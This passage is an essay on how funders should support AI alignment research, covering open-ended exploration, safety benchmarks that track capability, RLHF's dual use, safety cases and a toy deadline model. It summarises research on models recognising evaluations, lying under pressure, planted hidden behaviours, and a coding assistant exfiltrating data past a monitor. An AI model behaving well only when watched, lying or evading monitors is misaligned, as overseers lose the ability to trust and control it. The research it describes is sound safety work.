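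Olshausen and Field had their own goal in studying the visual cortex, as did the radio engineers who improved the vacuum tube. Neuroscience also had its own funders, though nobody looking for ways to control AI in 1996 would have paid for such a study. An alignment funder could learn from this example to hire people who read widely, or to bring in researchers from other fields, as the UK institute tries to do. The example doesn't show that the funder should have supported neuroscience.

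It is also too early to call sparse coding a stepping stone to safe AI. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simpler methods detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In a funding call that year, Open Philanthropy asked researchers to look beyond sparse autoencoders, noting that methods based on a model's internal workings had rarely outperformed those that study only its behaviour.

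### Steps that look unsafe

Stanley himself has applied the argument to safety. He told Jim O'Shaughnessy that "the things that lead to safety may appear unsafe", and that steps that look safe may make the world more dangerous. He therefore thinks it is dangerous to make permanent, airtight safety an objective, and wants room for work that doesn't look clearly safe. He added that the safest institution is probably one that can change as society does.

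Alignment researchers already take some steps of this kind. To test whether safety training works, they have deliberately given models hidden harmful behaviours and checked whether the training removes them. A funder who judged each project by its model's behaviour would have rejected this work, but Open Philanthropy marked it as one of its favourite areas because researchers could explain what they would learn from it. Unlike the robots in the mazes, the researchers could plan a detour, which shows that a funder can pursue safety without requiring every step to look safe.

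Stanley's warning is more useful for steps that nobody can explain beforehand, but a funder can't use it to tell which apparently dangerous projects will help. Most projects that look unsafe probably are unsafe. A company could cite the same warning to defend almost any risky experiment, so a funder would still need to ask how much harm the experiment could do if its expected benefits never came.

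### Benchmarks that follow capability

Funders who want evidence of progress often look at safety benchmarks, which can mislead them even if nobody cheats. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how closely such benchmarks follow a model's general ability. For each of dozens of models, they combined scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then measured how well that score predicted the model's rank on safety benchmarks.

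Scores on many of the safety benchmarks closely followed model capability. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the correlation was about 0.8. A laboratory could therefore improve its score by building a larger model and report this as progress on safety. Resistance to jailbreaks and some measures of social bias followed capability much less closely. On a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, more capable models generally looked more dangerous.

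A benchmark that correlates highly with general capabilities may still measure a worthwhile improvement, such as larger models repeating fewer misconceptions. But AI companies already have a commercial reason to build more capable models, so a charity that pays for the same improvement adds little. Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report the correlation and concentrate on safety problems that general progress doesn't solve. A low correlation isn't enough to make a benchmark useful, since a test that assigned random scores would also have one.

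Some later tests separate accuracy from honesty more carefully. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked models in a neutral setting what they believed, then pressured them to say something else. They counted a contradiction as a lie. Larger models held more accurate beliefs but weren't more honest, which a test of factual accuracy alone would have missed.

Even with better questions, a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could earn an excellent score. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use. Given one conversation of each kind, the best model picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. Chen and colleagues' automated agents at least avoided the problem with TruthfulQA. Their gains were measured against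 the same untrained model, so differences in model size couldn't explain them.

The benchmarks support one part of Stanley and Lehman's case, that a sensible-looking measure of progress can point in the wrong direction. But researchers found the fault by comparing the measure with what they wanted, and then designed better measures. They could do this only because they had a fairly clear goal.

### The cost of waiting

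Alignment funders may not be able to wait for an unexpected discovery, as astronomy funders usually can, because AI companies are building more capable systems in the meantime. Dalrymple said in 2025 that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, says in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that progress on alignment is "not happening fast enough" for the pace of AI development.

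Open Philanthropy acknowledged that basic research often takes years or decades to produce a usable technique, but gave some reasons to fund it anyway. AI might take a long time to become dangerously capable, or society might choose to slow it down. If neither happens, researchers could use AI assistants to speed up the research. That would require assistants people can trust, so researchers would have to solve some of the nearer-term problems first.

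Another objection is that some mistakes can't be undone. The case for tolerating failure, as in the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's long grants, assumes that a failed project wastes only time and money and that the researcher can then try something else. That is true of most grants for alignment research, including very strange ones, but not of releasing a dangerous system. Irreversible harm is therefore a much better argument against loosely supervised experiments with powerful AI systems than against paying a mathematician to explore an odd idea.

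The distinction is less clear when the research uses an open-ended search. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) examines AI systems that keep inventing new things, perhaps including new learning algorithms. People value such a system because they can't foresee what it will invent, but this also means they can't easily tell whether its inventions will be safe. Tighter controls may prevent harm but also stop the system from finding anything interesting. Lehman's involvement matters because he also co-wrote the book that recommends searching without objectives. However, the paper is about algorithms, and scientists, unlike a simple search program, can stop to discuss a worrying result.

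### Discoveries with two uses

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable. Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted a way to give AI systems goals that people find hard to write down, which was partly a safety problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), they trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which was better. A model learned to predict people's choices, and the robot learned to do what the model predicted they would like. With about 900 comparisons, one robot learned to do a backflip.

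OpenAI later applied the method to language models. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The method made models less likely to give untruthful or offensive answers, and far more useful as products. It became part of ChatGPT, which was released that November and brought a great deal of money and attention to AI.

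People disagree about whether RLHF did more good than harm, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano argued that it had only a modest effect on the speed of AI progress, since companies would soon have found other ways to make models useful. He also thought that later safety work needed it. Critics think it brought dangerous systems closer.

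The method advanced capability even though the researchers who developed it had a stated safety objective, yet this history is often cited as a warning against undirected research. Open-ended work may still carry a greater risk of advancing capability, because its results are harder to predict and researchers have less chance to consider the consequences beforehand. A funder could ask all applicants how their results might help people build more capable systems, whether their projects are directed or open-ended.

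ARIA's tools raise the same issue. The agency plans to release them freely, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to use them to train models that are better at formal reasoning. He calls this "a win-win", since the improved models would also make the tools more useful for checking software. He may be right, but it means a safety programme will deliberately help make AI more capable.

### Goals in a safety case

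A company deciding whether to release an AI system needs a definite question to answer. It can organise its answer as a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long prepared safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, describes several arguments that an AI developer could make, such as that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that controls would prevent it from causing one even if it tried.

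Suppose a company claims that its coding assistant can't secretly send data outside the company. It would have to show that the assistant has no unsupervised route to the internet, that a monitor catches attempts to create one, and that the assistant can't disable the monitor. If tests show that the monitor misses one attempt in five, researchers know what to improve. This is the kind of nearby objective that Stanley and Lehman accept.

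A safety case can also show problems that nobody knows how to solve. If its argument depends on knowing what the assistant intends and no method can reveal that, more engineering tasks won't help, and a funder has more reason to pay for exploration. The release decision still needs a stated goal, but the projects that eventually contribute to it don't all need to share that goal.

### How a deadline changes the choice

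The following example is illustrative, and its numbers aren't estimates. Suppose known methods produce 10 units of useful safety work a year. Exploration produces nothing for four years, then 30 units a year. If the field has *T* years and *T* is more than four, the totals are:

Known methods: 10*T*

Exploration: 30(*T* − 4)

Known methods and exploration produce the same amount when 30(*T* − 4) = 10*T*, or *T* = 6, where *T* is the number of years left. With five years left, known methods produce 50 units and exploration produces 30. With eight years left, known methods produce 80 units and exploration produces 120.

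The answer depends on the assumptions. If exploration works with probability *p* and otherwise produces nothing, its expected total is 30*p*(*T* − 4). The funder does better if it can return to known methods when exploration has failed after four years. With that option, exploration breaks even at *T* = 4 + 2/*p*.

| Assumptions | Years needed for exploration to break even |
|---|---|
| Original example | 6 |
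| Exploration takes two years to pay off | 3 |
| Exploration takes eight years to pay off | 12 |
| Exploration has a 50% chance of working, with no return to known methods | 12 |
| Exploration has a 50% chance of working, with a return to known methods after four years | 8 |
| Exploration has a chance of one in three or less, with no return | Never |
| Known methods produce 20 units a year | 12 |

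Better AI research tools don't automatically favour either side, as the second and last rows show. Exploration breaks even after three years if the tools halve the time it takes, but after twelve years if they only double the output of known methods, as agents that optimise benchmark scores might.

Uncertainty about the deadline can favour exploration, because exploration's output can't fall below zero if the deadline comes early but grows a lot if it comes late. Suppose that in exactly five years, known methods would produce 50 units and exploration 30. A funder who knew it had five years would choose known methods. If the deadline is instead equally likely to come after two years or eight, the average is still five years, and known methods still produce 50 units on average. But exploration produces nothing in two years and 120 units in eight, an average of 60.

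Dual use can reverse the result. With seven years left, exploration would produce 90 units and known methods 70. But if the discovery also speeds up AI and brings the deadline forward by a year, exploration would produce only 60.

If every unit of work has the same value, the funder maximizes the expected total by putting everything into one option. A mixed portfolio becomes best when the field needs some minimum amount of work whichever deadline is real. Suppose the deadline may come after three years or twelve, and the field needs 15 units in the short case and 150 in the long one because AI systems will be more capable after twelve years.

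| Share spent on exploration | Units after 3 years | Units after 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 120 |
| 25% | 22.5 | 150 |
| 50% | 15 | 180 |
| All | 0 | 240 |

Only a share between 25% and 50% meets both requirements. A mixture can also be best if the first units of safety work matter more than later ones. For instance, let the value of the work be the square root of the number of units, and let both deadlines be equally likely. If a share *s* goes to exploration, the expected value is:

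½√[30(1 − *s*)] + ½√[120(1 + *s*)]

This is highest when *s* is 60%, at 8.7. Spending everything on known methods gives 8.2, and spending everything on exploration gives 7.7.

Real funders don't know any of these numbers, and the example treats a unit of exploration as interchangeable with a unit of known work. But it does show how two funders who agree with everything Stanley and Lehman say about discovery can still want to fund different projects, because one thinks there are three years left and the other thinks there are twelve. ARIA gave shorter timelines as one of its reasons for moving towards cybersecurity, where feedback comes quickly, and its funded teams will now work in eight-week cycles.

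### Ways to fund unlisted work

A funder persuaded by the modest version of the argument could reserve a share of its budget for work outside its list. The *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts that Coefficient Giving will spend $1 billion in 2026. Five percent of that would be $50 million, more than Coefficient Giving planned to spend on its whole 2025 call for technical research. The share would probably have to be a minimum, because when the US National Science Foundation allowed its officers to spend up to 5% on exploratory grants, they spent less than 1%. No alignment funder has published evidence on what share works best.

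Grant length also matters. Open Philanthropy expected single projects to last between six months and two years, which is too short for a delay like the four-year one in the example. It also offered money for new academic laboratories and general support for research organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives general support, which avoids tying people to a project, but recipients still have to apply again in later rounds.

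Separate competitions would let unfamiliar proposals compete with one another instead of with safer ones. Franzoni and Veugelers conclude that funders disadvantage bold proposals, especially when they compete directly with conventional ones. But they also found a disadvantage in European and Swiss programmes created for ambitious research, so creating a separate programme isn't enough if the reviewers keep their old habits. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives its tracks different recommenders, which is more likely to change the decisions. In 2025 its Freedom Track recommended about $14 million, compared with the $2 million to $4 million the fund had expected, and much of that went to organisations that the other tracks had given little or nothing.

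Small first grants let a funder try more ideas for the same money. With $3 million, a funder could make three grants of $1 million, or give 20 researchers $50,000 each and then $1 million to each of the best two. The second plan is better only if the early results show which ideas are worth continuing. In a deceptive field they may not, and the AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested abandoned some promising ideas after weak early experiments. First-stage reviewers need to ask what a researcher has learned as well as whether the method worked.

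The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes quick "speculation grants", usually within a month of approval, while a full round takes six to eight months. An applicant normally needs a speculation grant to enter the full round, which is why more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. EA Funds is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund, which promises early, fast grants and tolerance of failure but is too new to have results. Starting small also lets a funder stop early. ARIA had paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, so it could cancel its competition before committing the £18 million.

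Golden tickets would come closest to Stanley's idea of interestingness. Manifund, an online platform, already does something similar by letting individual "regrantors" choose what to fund. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that it gave about $6 million in 234 grants in 2025, an average of roughly $26,000. A bad choice at that size wastes little money, and one person's strong interest may be enough to get an unusual project started. But nobody has shown that such grants lead to better alignment research than a panel's choices would, and support from a single reviewer was a poor guide to which rejected machine-learning papers would do well. Manifund makes its grants public, so researchers could at least compare its regrantors' choices with those of larger funders in the same year, including the projects that produced nothing.
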